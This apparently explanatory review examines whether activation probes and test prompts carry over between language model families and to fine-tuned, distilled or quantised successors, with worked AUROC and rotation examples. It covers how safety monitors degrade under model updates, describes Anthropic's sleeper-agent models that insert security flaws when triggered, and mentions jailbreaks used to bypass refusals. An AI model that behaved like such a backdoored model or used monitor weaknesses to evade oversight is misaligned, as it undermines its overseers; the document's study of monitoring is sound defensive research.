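# Do detection methods and test prompts carry over from one family of language models to another?

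## What can be carried from one model to another, and how is success measured?

Researchers study large language models with detectors and test prompts. A detector flags some property of a model's input, output or internal computation, such as a harmful request or an invented fact. A test prompt is an input chosen because it brings out a particular behaviour, such as a refusal or a false answer. Researchers usually develop these tools on one model or a handful of models. A tool transfers if it still works on another model, and whether it does depends a good deal on what is carried over and what counts as working.

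The question matters in practice because models are replaced and modified. The four models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) each had at least two successors within months. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that operators also compress models already in service to save money, or train them further for a particular use, while leaving the detector unchanged. Some live products use these detectors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work behind the ones Google runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyber-attacks.

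Running a detector of this kind takes little extra computation, since it reuses numbers that the model computes anyway. Most of the effort goes into building and checking it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in thousands of answers. They call the method expensive, and its labels matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 sampled cases. Anyone who has to repeat this work for every release would want to know how much of it they can skip.

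### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and most detectors that use a model's internals use this stream. The length of an activation, called the model's width, is 4,096 numbers for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma are model families, which are lines of models from one developer that share a design and a training approach.

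A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation x by a weight, add up the results, and add an offset b:

score = w · x + b

The probe flags a request if its score passes a threshold. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on the request's position along that direction. Tsatsos points out that an activation can therefore move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score.

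Two common ways of finding w are logistic regression and the difference of class means. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the scores predict the labels of the training examples as well as possible. The difference of class means is calculated directly: one averages the activations for the harmful requests and for the harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method in *The Geometry of Truth* to separate true statements from false ones. The offset b can then be set so that the boundary lies halfway between the two projected means, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026).

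In an invented model with a width of two, suppose harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0), and putting the boundary halfway between the averages gives b = −4. A new request at (2.5, 5) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 5 − 4 = 1, which is above zero, so the probe flags it.

The two methods can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a second, unrelated feature overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, while the difference of means leaves it in. Other choices also matter, such as which layer and tokens to use. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of a prompt, and Duan takes only the final one. All these choices are part of the procedure that produced the probe, which is distinct from the probe itself.

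### Five ways to move a detector

Suppose a team has a probe that detects harmful requests in Llama and now wants to protect Qwen. The team could carry over any of five things.

| Carried over | Needed from Qwen to set up | Needed from Qwen to run |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Nothing | Activations in Llama's coordinates |
| Translated probe | Activations on unlabelled texts | Activations |
| Refitted procedure | Activations on the labelled requests | Activations |
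| Labelled data only | Activations on the labelled requests, and a new choice of method | Activations |
| Reader model | Nothing | Text |

A **frozen probe** keeps its weights and offset. Duan formally defines the test as fitting the probe on one model's activations, then using it unchanged on the other model's activations for the same held-out examples. The test assumes that the two models have the same architecture, so that layer 12 in one corresponds to layer 12 in the other. A probe with 4,096 weights, fitted on Llama, cannot be applied to Qwen's activations, which have 3,584 numbers. Even if the widths matched, the probe would not carry over, because separately trained models do not share coordinates. Frozen probes make most sense for successors, which developers derive from an earlier model by fine-tuning, distillation (training on another model's outputs) or quantisation (storing the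 weights less precisely).

A **translated probe** gets round the mismatch with a map. The team runs the same ordinary texts through both models and fits a matrix M and an offset c so that M x + c, where x is Qwen's activation, comes close to Llama's activation for the same text. Putting this into Llama's formula gives

w · (M x + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · x + (w · c + b)

The right-hand side is again a linear probe, now with 3,584 weights, and it runs directly on Qwen. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between small and large models of one family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted them between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, using 12,800 neutral texts and no labels. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across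 Language Models*, describe each text by its similarity to a shared set of reference texts, or anchors, and train the probe on those similarities, which removes the need for a fitted map.

With a **refitted procedure**, the team applies the same requests, labels and fitting method to Qwen's activations to get new weights. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), researchers passed one set of contrasting prompts through 15 models from four families and computed a new difference of means at every layer of each, to test whether the activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. The best layer has to be found again for each model. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that, within the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the best layer lies later in the smaller models and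 earlier in the larger ones. A successful refit on Qwen shows that the procedure works there, but it is not evidence that the weights fitted on Llama would have worked.

Sometimes the team reuses **only the labelled data** and picks a new method for Qwen. A label such as "harmful" describes the request, so it holds for any model that receives it. But a label such as "gave an unsafe answer" describes one model's behaviour and may not hold for another. To build detectors of unsafe answers, Bakker and Louizos therefore had each model write its own answers and had a separate safety model label them. A shortcut is to run the new model over text that the old one wrote and keep the existing labels. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector of invented facts on Mistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral, using answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and it did about as well as one trained on Mistral's own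 answers.

With a **reader model**, the probe stays on Llama, which processes the text that Qwen receives or writes. This suits a team that can use Qwen only through a chat window. It requires running a second model on every text, a drawback that Obeso and colleagues point out. The probe also can't detect anything that Qwen computes but does not write down, because Llama's activations reflect only the words and Llama's own processing of them. This limitation may matter little for harmful requests, since the harm is usually present in the request itself.

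The table does not include the work of checking the probe. The team can build a translated probe without labels, but must test it on examples with trusted labels to know how well it works on Qwen. The team can reuse the old test set if the probe detects harmful requests, but somebody has to label new examples if it detects a property of Qwen's own answers.

### Two claims about prompts

Any language model accepts text, so a prompt can be used on another model unchanged. People make two kinds of claim about such prompts, and each needs different evidence. One is that a prompt that brings out some behaviour in Llama brings out the same behaviour in Qwen. The other is that the prompt can be used to tell models apart, because they respond to it differently. A prompt chosen for that purpose is called a difference-exposing prompt.

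A prompt that gets Llama, Qwen and Gemma all to explain how to pick a lock carries over perfectly but is useless for distinguishing the three. One that gets the explanation from Llama while Qwen and Gemma refuse is excellent for exposing differences, even though it fails to carry over as a way of bringing out the behaviour. In-between cases are common because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A prompt that works on 90% of attempts with Llama and 40% with Qwen partly carries over and partly distinguishes the two models.

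Real collections of prompts are mixed in the same way. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 trivia questions and compared which ones each model could not answer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The values ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, so the models failed on many of the same questions but differed on a fair number.

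Test prompts that fail to carry over to a new model can also make it hard to tell whether a detector has carried over. When Bakker and Louizos gave three newer models the prompts from BeaverTails, a 2023 safety dataset, only 1.0% to 4.8% of the answers were unsafe. With so few unsafe answers, the estimates of how well a detector of such answers transferred were noisy.

### AUROC, recall and the share kept

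A good detector gives harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose five harmful requests score 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3, and ten harmless ones score 8, 4 and eight values below 3. Pairing each harmful request with each harmless one gives 50 pairs. The harmful request at 9 scores higher than all ten harmless ones. Those at 7, 6 and 5 each score higher than all but the one at 8, and the request at 3 scores higher than all but the two at 8 and 4. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 10 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 8 = 45 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90.

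A working detector also needs a threshold, and when most requests are harmless, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures the share of harmful requests caught when the share of harmless requests flagged is capped. In the example, a cap of 10% allows one false alarm, so the threshold can be set at 4.5, and recall is four out of five, or 80%. If the team tolerates no false alarms, the threshold has to rise above 8, and recall drops to 20%. The AUROC is 0.90 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

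A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases at a low false-positive rate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations in which a lot is at stake for the user or others. Their best design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development data, but the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 detected 64% of cases at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Changing the model can widen this gap. For harmfulness probes on updated models, Duan found a median loss of only 0.024 in AUROC but 0.10 in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

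Recall at one threshold can depend on very few examples. In the invented case, a single harmless request, the one at 8, makes the difference between 20% and 80% recall. For this reason, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) summarises performance over a range of false-positive rates, from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

Neither measure shows whether the old threshold still works on the new model, either. If every score in the example fell by 5 points when the detector moved to Qwen, the order of the scores would not change, so AUROC would still be 0.90. Recall at 10% false positives would still be 80% if the team set a new threshold using harmless requests run on Qwen, but with the old threshold of 4.5 the detector would catch nothing.

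To compare results across tasks, researchers often ask how much of the achievable performance survived the move. The share of above-chance performance kept is

share kept = (transfer AUROC − 0.5) / (same-model AUROC − 0.5)

where the same-model figure comes from a probe trained on the target itself. If Qwen's own probe reaches 0.90 and the one carried over from Llama reaches 0.80, the share is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%.

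Sadeghi and Becker use this ratio but explain that it overstates how much performance carries over. AUROC is compressed near the top of its scale, so large differences in separation look small. Assuming bell-shaped scores, they therefore convert each AUROC into d′, the distance between the average harmful and average harmless scores in units of the scores' spread. The invented probes have d′ values of 1.81 and 1.19, so the share kept falls from 75% to 66%. Sadeghi and Becker's own translated probes kept 81% to 91% by AUROC and 65% to 79% by d′. Tsatsos also reports a "share kept" but computes it from d′, so those percentages are not directly comparable with the AUROC ones.

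The share of performance kept also depends on which same-model probe is used for comparison. Bakker and Louizos transferred an anchor-based probe that predicts whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct, and it scored 0.780. It kept 88% of the above-chance performance when compared with an anchor-based probe trained on the target model (0.818), and all of it when compared with an ordinary probe trained on the target (0.779). A useless detector can also have a high share, since 0.54 for a transferred probe against 0.55 for a same-model probe gives 80%, though neither does much better than chance.

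## Does a probe work unchanged on an unrelated model?

A probe usually does not work unchanged on an unrelated model. Many models differ in width, which prevents a probe fitted on one from running on the other. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe fitted on either will run on the other, but when researchers have tried this, the scores have been about as useful as guesses.

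### Why a direction has no fixed meaning outside its model

Each weight in a probe multiplies the number at one position in the model's activation, and what that number represents depends only on the model. During training, the later layers learn to use whatever arrangement the earlier layers produce, and many other arrangements would have worked just as well.

A thought experiment makes this precise. In simplified form, each layer reads the residual stream x by multiplying it by a matrix, W_in, and writes to the stream through another matrix, W_out. Choose a rotation R, which turns every activation about the origin but keeps all lengths and angles the same. Then build a second model by replacing every writing matrix W_out with R W_out and every reading matrix W_in with W_in Rᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation. (The table that turns tokens into the first activations counts as a writing matrix,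 and the matrix that turns the last activations into predictions counts as a reading one.) The stream in the second model is R x, and each layer reads

(W_in Rᵀ)(R x) = W_in x

which is exactly what it read before. The two models therefore give identical outputs for every text, and no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. But the score of a frozen probe changes from w · x + b to w · (R x) + b. To get the old scores back, one has to rotate the weights as well, since (R w) · (R x) = w · x.

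A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose model A represents harmful requests at (1, 0) and harmless ones at (−1, 0). The difference of means gives w = (2, 0) and b = 0, so harmful requests score 2 and harmless ones −2. Model B has the same representations rotated by 90°, with harmful requests at (0, 1) and harmless ones at (0, −1). A's probe gives the harmful requests 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 and the harmless ones 2 × 0 + 0 × (−1) = 0. Because the scores are identical, the AUROC is 0.5. Refitting on B gives w = (0, 2), which separates the classes perfectly.

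A frozen probe can also do worse than guessing. If B's activations were A's rotated by 180 degrees, B's harmful requests would lie at (−1, 0). A's probe would score them −2, below all the harmless ones, so the AUROC would be 0.

### Limits of the rotation argument

Real transformers rescale an activation before each layer uses it, and this step can make the model depend on its particular coordinate system. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models divide the activation by its overall size, which a rotation does not change, and then multiply each number by a separate learned factor, which breaks the rotational symmetry. But these factors can be merged into the next weight matrix without changing what the model computes, and the rotation argument then applies again.

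Training is a more serious complication, because the argument covers which models would behave identically but not which of them training is likely to produce. Developers mostly train language models with Adam or a similar method, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately. Such methods treat individual coordinates differently from mixtures of them, and trained models often have a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. So the orientation of a real model's activations is probably not completely arbitrary.

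Even so, the numbering of the coordinates is arbitrary. If the coordinates are shuffled, and all the weights and learned factors are shuffled to match, the model produces the same outputs and would train the same way from then on. The role each coordinate ends up with therefore depends on the random numbers the developer starts from. Shuffling alone is enough to make a frozen probe fail. In the example, swapping the two coordinates moves (1, 0) to (0, 1), just as the quarter turn did.

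### Direct tests between models of equal width

Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the only two models in their main group with the same width and number of layers. The models answered multiple-choice questions from three collections, each in a two-option and a four-option version. Some probes predicted which letter the model was about to choose, and others predicted which letter was correct. All the probes used the activation at the end of the prompt, from a layer about four-fifths of the way through the model.

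The frozen probes had an average AUROC of 0.480. Probes trained and tested on the same model averaged 0.966 across the six models in the study, so the information was detectable.

The 24 results vary widely around the average, from 0.196 to 0.695, with 16 of them between 0.4 and 0.6. Some also changed considerably from one random seed to another. The lowest came from a probe fitted on Llama to pick the correct answer to science questions. On Mistral, it ranked the cases backwards about four times out of five. Flipping its sign would have given an AUROC of 0.804, but a team without labelled examples from Mistral would have had no reason to flip it.

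For predicting the letter that a model will choose, Bakker and Louizos report that anchored probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.95 in both directions between Llama and Mistral. Anchored probes do not read the raw activations, so this result does not show that ordinary probes transfer unchanged. Ordinary probes scored between 0.359 and 0.695 on the same task.

The ordinary probes did no better at safety monitoring. Bakker and Louizos trained them to recognise unsafe answers to prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The probes averaged 0.497 when moved between Llama and Mistral, with four results ranging from 0.444 to 0.558. Probes tested on the same model they were trained on averaged 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat across the six models.

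Other kinds of detector fail in the same way. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested three established detectors of hallucinated answers on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, three models of equal width. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of seven benchmarks, covering factual questions, conversation, mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. The detectors were the difference of class means from Marks and Tegmark; a semantic entropy probe, which is a linear probe that predicts how much the meaning of a model's answer would vary if the question were asked again; and SAPLMA, a small neural network. All three worked well on the model that supplied their training data but performed close to random guessing on the other two.

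Deng and colleagues also trained a two-layer neural network on the raw activations of one model and applied it to another. The AUROC was close to chance, between about 0.47 and 0.52, for all five pairs they tried. Most of the pairs had unequal widths, so they matched the lengths by spreading each activation over 8,192 slots and filling the gaps with zeros. There is no reason to expect a given slot to mean the same thing in both models after this step. The transfer from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B is a fairer test, since models of equal width get identical padding, but it also failed. Two other pairs, including Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, each came from a single family but differed in size. The detector failed on these too, at least with this crude way of matching them.

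Deng and colleagues tested whether the trained detectors they used for comparison would also fail on new questions when the model stayed the same. They trained the detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. Average AUROCs were 0.64 to 0.68, which is weak but clearly above the near-chance scores that the same methods got on an unfamiliar model family. This suggests that the failure on a new family was not simply due to poor detectors, but the two experiments used different training data, so the comparison is not conclusive.

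### How similar are the directions themselves?

Researchers can also compare directions without running any detector. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) compared refusal directions to identify which base model another model came from. They ran about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through each model. At every layer, they took the difference between the mean final-token activations for the two classes and scaled it to length one. They then averaged these differences over the middle 90% of layers and scaled the result to length one again, which gave one "refusal vector" per model. Because this vector summarises many layers, it is not quite the same as a probe that reads a single layer.

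Xu and Sheng compared the vectors of eight independently trained models of around 7 billion parameters, including Mistral, Qwen2.5, BLOOM, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. They report that the similarity, ignoring its sign, averages below 0.01, but the 28 values they list average about 0.012, and the largest is 0.031. Even Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which come from the same developer, had a similarity of 0.007.

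Xu and Sheng do not explain how they compared the vector from Qwen2.5-7B, which has a width of 3,584, with longer vectors from other models. The average stays at about 0.012 without the seven pairs that involve Qwen.

We would expect values like these from directions chosen at random. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions becomes (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096. The typical size of a coordinate, meaning the square root of the average square, is therefore 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. The typical size of Xu and Sheng's 28 values, calculated the same way, is 0.015.

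A cosine near zero between the directions in two models shows that the models do not share coordinates. It does not show whether they organise requests in a similar way, so we cannot conclude from it that the eight models have different concepts of a harmful request. In the two-dimensional example, the directions in A and B have a cosine of exactly 0, although B behaves identically to A and separates the classes just as well.

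Deng and colleagues compared the models in their five pairs using a measure that rotation does not affect. For each of 5,000 examples, they found the ten other examples with the most similar activations in each model, then counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap for raw activations was between 3% and 11%, against 0.2% for lists drawn at random. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of the other's, the lists would be identical. The models therefore share some structure but differ by much more than a rotation. Part of the difference may come from the texts, since each model had written its own answers to the questions.

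### Why some frozen probes appear to work

Near-zero cosines explain why frozen probes have an average AUROC of about 0.5, but they don't immediately explain results as far apart as 0.196 and 0.695. If the target model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90 (a d′ of 1.81) and activations vary equally in every direction, a frozen probe at a cosine of 0.016 to the right direction would have a d′ of 1.81 × 0.016, or about 0.03, and so an AUROC of 0.51. On these assumptions, nearly every result should be very close to 0.5.

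Real activations vary a great deal along some directions and very little along most others. If the two classes differ along one of the high-variance directions, even a nearly random probe can detect the difference, but it is as likely to rank the cases in the wrong order as in the right one.

A 2024 experiment by the AI developer Anthropic shows that a random direction can score well as a detector by chance. It used "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions as detectors of the prompts that set off the bad behaviour, most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. The difference between the two kinds of coding prompt was one of the most prominent features of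 this model's activations, possibly because of how the researchers had inserted the trigger. One good result from a frozen probe on an unrelated model is therefore weak evidence that the two models share a direction, especially if somebody picked it from many attempts.

In the main result of the same experiment, a procedure for building probes carried over between base models, with the probe refitted to each one. Anthropic built a detector from just two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Subtracting the activation for "yes" from the one for "no" gave a direction that identified the dangerous prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The same two texts and subtraction also worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic fitted each direction on the model it was tested on, so the result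 doesn't show that a frozen probe transfers.

A probe is more likely to work unchanged on a model that shares a base with the one it was fitted on, because both models start from the same activation coordinates. Tsatsos applied probes unchanged to distilled versions of the models they were fitted on, and the AUROC on one set of safety prompts fell by at most 0.011.

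## Does a probe still work after its model is fine-tuned, distilled or quantised?

A probe often still works on models derived from the one it was trained on. Probes for harmful requests have lost almost no AUROC after distillation and instruction tuning, but probes for personal information have often failed after a small amount of fine-tuning. Even a probe that still ranks prompts well can start to flag far too many of them, because its scores have shifted relative to the old threshold.

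### Why successors are the favourable case

A successor starts from the finished weights of an earlier model instead of random numbers. If coordinate 17 helps to represent harmful requests in the earlier model, the successor's later layers already read that information from coordinate 17. Further training may stretch or tilt the representation, but moving it to other coordinates would not lower the training loss. Quantisation usually disturbs the representation less, since it mainly rounds the weights to a small set of values (16 in a 4-bit format).

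Tsatsos compared activations for the same prompts before and after distillation and found average cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96. For models trained further by reinforcement learning alone, the cosines were at least 0.9998, and the AUROC of the base model's probe changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had barely changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of Olmo, a family of open models. The directions before and after post-training had a cosine of 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Between the later stages, the cosine was at least 0.998. For comparison, the refusal directions of unrelated models had cosines of about 0.01.

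### Distillation and instruction tuning

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Each base model had two successors, one of which was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the other by training the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

The probes learned to separate the 200 unsafe prompts in the XSTest test set from the 250 safe ones. Both kinds contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a person?" (unsafe) and "How can I kill a Python process?" (safe). Tsatsos held out one group of prompt types at a time for testing and averaged the results over the eight groups. The probes clearly beat a classifier given only the text.

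| Base model | AUROC on base | On distilled model | On chat model | Rotation, distilled | Rotation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 34.9° | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The last two columns give the angle between the base model's safety direction (the difference of its class means) and the successor's. The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC of the unchanged probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a second prompt collection that Tsatsos never used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out a modest loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the XSTest interval extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty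 is larger because the eight training sets overlap.

A probe can do better on a successor model than on the base model it was fitted to, probably because the successors separate the two classes a little more clearly. A new probe trained on the successor beat the original probe's result on the base model in all eight of Tsatsos's cases. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports something similar for probes that detect true statements in OLMo-3, where post-training lowered the error at every number of training labels. An unchanged AUROC can therefore hide some loss, since the transferred probe was worse than the successor's own probe in all eight of Tsatsos's cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

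### How a direction can rotate without spoiling the probe

Suppose that the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds in the successor, with spread σ in every direction and a distance D between their centres. The best probe reads along the line joining the centres and achieves a separation of d′ = D/σ. A probe at an angle θ to that line sees the centres only D cos θ apart, while the spread stays the same, so

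d′ = (D/σ) cos θ

The transferred probe should then keep a fraction cos θ of the separation. For distilled Llama, θ is 35.1°, so cos θ is 0.82. The model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Keeping 82% of that gives a d′ of 1.71, or an AUROC of 0.886. Even a 35° rotation should therefore lower the AUROC by only about 0.04. The transferred probe actually reached 0.897.

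For the four distilled models, Tsatsos measured shares of 0.88 to 0.98, higher than the 0.82 to 0.86 predicted from the angles. The suggested explanation is that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights and so cannot affect the score.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how this could work. In the base model, the class centres differ by (2, 0) and the spread is 1 in every direction. Fine-tuning adds a difference along the second coordinate, so the centres now differ by (2, 1.2) and the safety direction has turned by 31°. The old probe uses only the first coordinate, so its scores and AUROC stay the same. Its d′ is still 2, while a new probe using both coordinates could achieve √(2² + 1.2²) = 2.33. The old probe therefore keeps cos 31°, or 86%, of the available separation.

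If activations vary three times as much along the second coordinate, the extra difference is nearly useless, because the best possible d′ is only √(2² + (1.2/3)²) = 2.04. The old probe keeps 98% of that, although the angle is still 31°.

Tsatsos's evidence for this account is thin. It comes from four distilled models, and among the four chat models the share was above cos θ in two and below it in two. But the angle is clearly a poor guide to how well a probe transfers. The rotation also does not seem to be specific to how the models represent safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

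### Probes that predict a model's own answers

The probes discussed so far detect a property of the prompt. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tried the harder task of predicting what the model itself would answer. They asked base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B for numbers that chat models often refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of drug abuse in an occupation. They then trained probes to predict the models' answers from the activations for a harmless sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation.

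Next, they applied the probes unchanged to the chat versions. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, to obtain answers for comparison. On many questions, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model did. Results were best for countries. Transfer was often much worse for political figures and invented names, though in many of these cases the chat model's own probe was poor too.

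A failure in this test is hard to interpret because the chat model's answer may have changed as well as its activations. The successes also somewhat overstate how well the probes transfer, because Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer for each question and measure correlation, which stays the same if every prediction is too high by the same amount.

### Small updates that do more damage

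Operators often adapt a model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. As *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) sets out, LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

output = W₀x + (α/r) B A x

Here r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the update can affect, and α is a constant that scales the update. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, then A and B together have 131,072 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. QLoRA does the same but stores W₀ in 4-bit form to save memory. Training so few weights can still have a large effect, because the update can be strong along the few directions it affects.

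Duan tested frozen probes on twelve updates of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four kinds of probe covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and what Duan calls refusal-compliance, for which the probe learned to separate the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest. The updates were five forms of quantisation, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information), the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter for safety. Duan probed six layers and trained each probe on five random subsamples. Some quantised versions of Gemma were not available, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells.

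| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 0.8% to 3.3%, by type | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The experiment is smaller than it looks from the number of cells. Merging an adapter means adding B A to W₀ in advance, which leaves the calculation the same apart from rounding, so the two LoRA rows are nearly one result counted twice. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters, four per model. Duan did retrain the safety adapter with different random seeds, and the median changes differed by at most 0.024.

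Neither QLoRA nor LoRA was consistently worse for probes when Bakker and Louizos trained both types of adapter on the same refusal examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, probes lost 0.048 with QLoRA and 0.081 with LoRA at one number of examples, and 0.058 and 0.051 at another. Duan describes QLoRA as especially damaging, but the QLoRA row in Duan's results contains only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training, so the difference may not be due to the adapter.

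What a probe was trained to detect mattered at least as much as the choice of adapter. Across all updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 7.9% of cells for refusal-compliance, 21.0% for high stakes, 35.9% for harmful requests and 57.1% for personal information. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which the model may represent along directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some adapters were also trained to rewrite text containing personal information.

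Part of the contrast comes from the AUROC scale. The median probe started at 0.848 for personal information and 0.993 for refusal-compliance. If each lost 20% of its d′, the first would fall by 0.053, which counts as a large drop, and the second by only 0.018. But a contrast remains when the median results are converted to d′, with a loss of roughly 31% for personal information and 8% for refusal-compliance.

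### Do the two studies conflict?

Tsatsos found almost no loss after heavy retraining, but Duan found frequent losses after light retraining. Much of this difference comes from the property being detected. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, the same prompts as Tsatsos, and its median change was only −0.005. It had 50 large drops. Even if all of them came from fine-tuned models, they would make up 12% of its fine-tuning cells, compared with 43% to 54% for all four probes together.

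But the choice of property cannot be the whole explanation, because XSTest probes are not always stable, even on one of the models that Duan used. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes on XSTest and read the same six layers as Duan. After small refusal updates, their ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.080 to 0.098 on Qwen2.5-3B.

There is contrary evidence for harmful requests too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports 18 tests on 16 publicly released model updates, including base models turned into chat models and new versions of existing chat models. Eleven of the tests used WildGuardMix, the dataset behind Duan's harmful-request probe. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests.

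The two original studies differ in several other ways.

| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model | Chat model |
| Update | Full release by a developer | Small adapter or quantisation |
| Prompt | Raw text | Chat format |
| Tokens read | Average of the last eight | Final token only |
| Layer | Best layer on training data | Six fixed layers |
| Main result | Average change | Share of cells with a large drop |

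The choice of layer probably matters. Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, chose the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106, and by 0.157 when they fitted the probe with a weaker penalty on large weights. Duan's averages include early and late layers that a team might never choose.

The position of the token that a probe reads may matter as well. In a chat format, the final token comes after the user's text, among the markers that introduce the model's reply. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined how training a model to be an assistant changes its judgments about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models, Laubrock swapped activations between the versions from before and after this training. From the middle layers onward, swapping the activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change in answers, while swapping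 those of the text itself did not. A probe on the final token would therefore read a part of the prompt where fine-tuning has more effect. Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the whole user message, which may have made their probes more stable.

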